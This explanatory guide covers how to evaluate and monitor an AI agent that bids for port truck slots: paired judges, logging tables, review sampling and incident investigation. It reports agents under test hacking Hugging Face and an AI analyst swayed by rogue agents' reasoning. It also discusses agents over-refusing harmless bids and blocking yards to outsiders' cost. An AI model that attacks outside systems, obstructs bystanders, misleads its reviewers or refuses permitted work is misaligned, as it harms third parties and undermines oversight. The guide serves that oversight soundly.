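Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, measured how much harm a judge misses when it reads only the transcript of what an agent did and said. A second judge couldn't see the transcript but could inspect the files and accounts the agent had changed. In two of the three test environments, the transcript judge caught 53 percent of confirmed harms, and the two judges together caught 94 percent. In the third, the figures were 67 and 77 percent.

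The extra coverage brings more false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge raised 6 and the other judge raised 14. A single judge with access to both kinds of evidence was no better, because it inspected less. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend using two separate judges and flagging a run whenever either reports harm.

A weak judge can badly distort the error rates. If a judge catches only 53 percent of harmful moves and records 8 violations in 100 trials, the real number is probably about 15. To check the judge, the developer can give it two polite logs and two rude logs of the same bid, with a blocked yard in one polite log and one rude log. A judge that flags both rude logs and neither polite one is grading tone instead of harm. For the yard test, it would be simpler to have the simulated port count the trucks that couldn't get out.

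Agents under test harmed real organizations in 2026, including the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. Such tests therefore need a sealed environment, in which the port, the shippers and Birch are simulated and the agent can't reach any real system or person.

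### What to log and review after deployment

Once the agent works for Alder, nobody knows in advance which moves are harmful, so the developer needs records to find out later.

| What to log | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Every booking, and whether a truck used it | Whether the agent holds places it doesn't need |
| What the agent looked up before each move | Whether it checked for outsiders |
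| Its estimate of outsiders' losses, and the real loss if known | Whether its estimates are usually too low |
| Every message to rivals and sellers, in full | Lies, threats and talk about prices |
| Every bid it declined, with the reason | Whether it refuses harmless moves |
| Every question to the principal, with the answer | Whether it asks when it should |
| The versions of the model, instructions and limits | Whether an update changed its behavior |

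Declined bids are easy to leave out because nothing happens when an agent doesn't bid. Without them, the developer can't estimate the over-refusal rate and will notice only complaints about harm, so they will tend to keep tightening the limits.

The agent's own explanations should carry less weight than the other records. When METR's investigators studied the Hugging Face attack, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the report as saying that reading everything by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. But The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

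Many checks at a port require no judgment. A short program can compare bookings with gate records every night and list each slot that stayed empty. People can then read the cases it finds, every case in which the agent expected a loss above its limit, every complaint from an outsider, and a random sample of the agent's other moves. The sample has to be fairly large. If 1 percent of those moves break the rule, a reviewer who reads 60 has a 45 percent chance of finding at least one violation, while one who reads 300 has a 95 percent chance.

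Outsiders also need a way to complain, because a shipper stuck in a yard may not know which firm sent the truck that was in the way. The terminal can record which truck it was and pass complaints to that firm.

Serious cases need an investigation as well as a corrected limit. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators should establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning developed. They should also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. For a blocked yard, the developer can test this by replaying the case with fifty trucks instead of ten, or with an ambulance among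 them.

The developer can then turn each confirmed violation into a new pair by adding a version in which the same move hurts no outsider. Some of these pairs should be kept out of the agent's training. Otherwise, a later version may learn to avoid blocking that particular yard but still block others.
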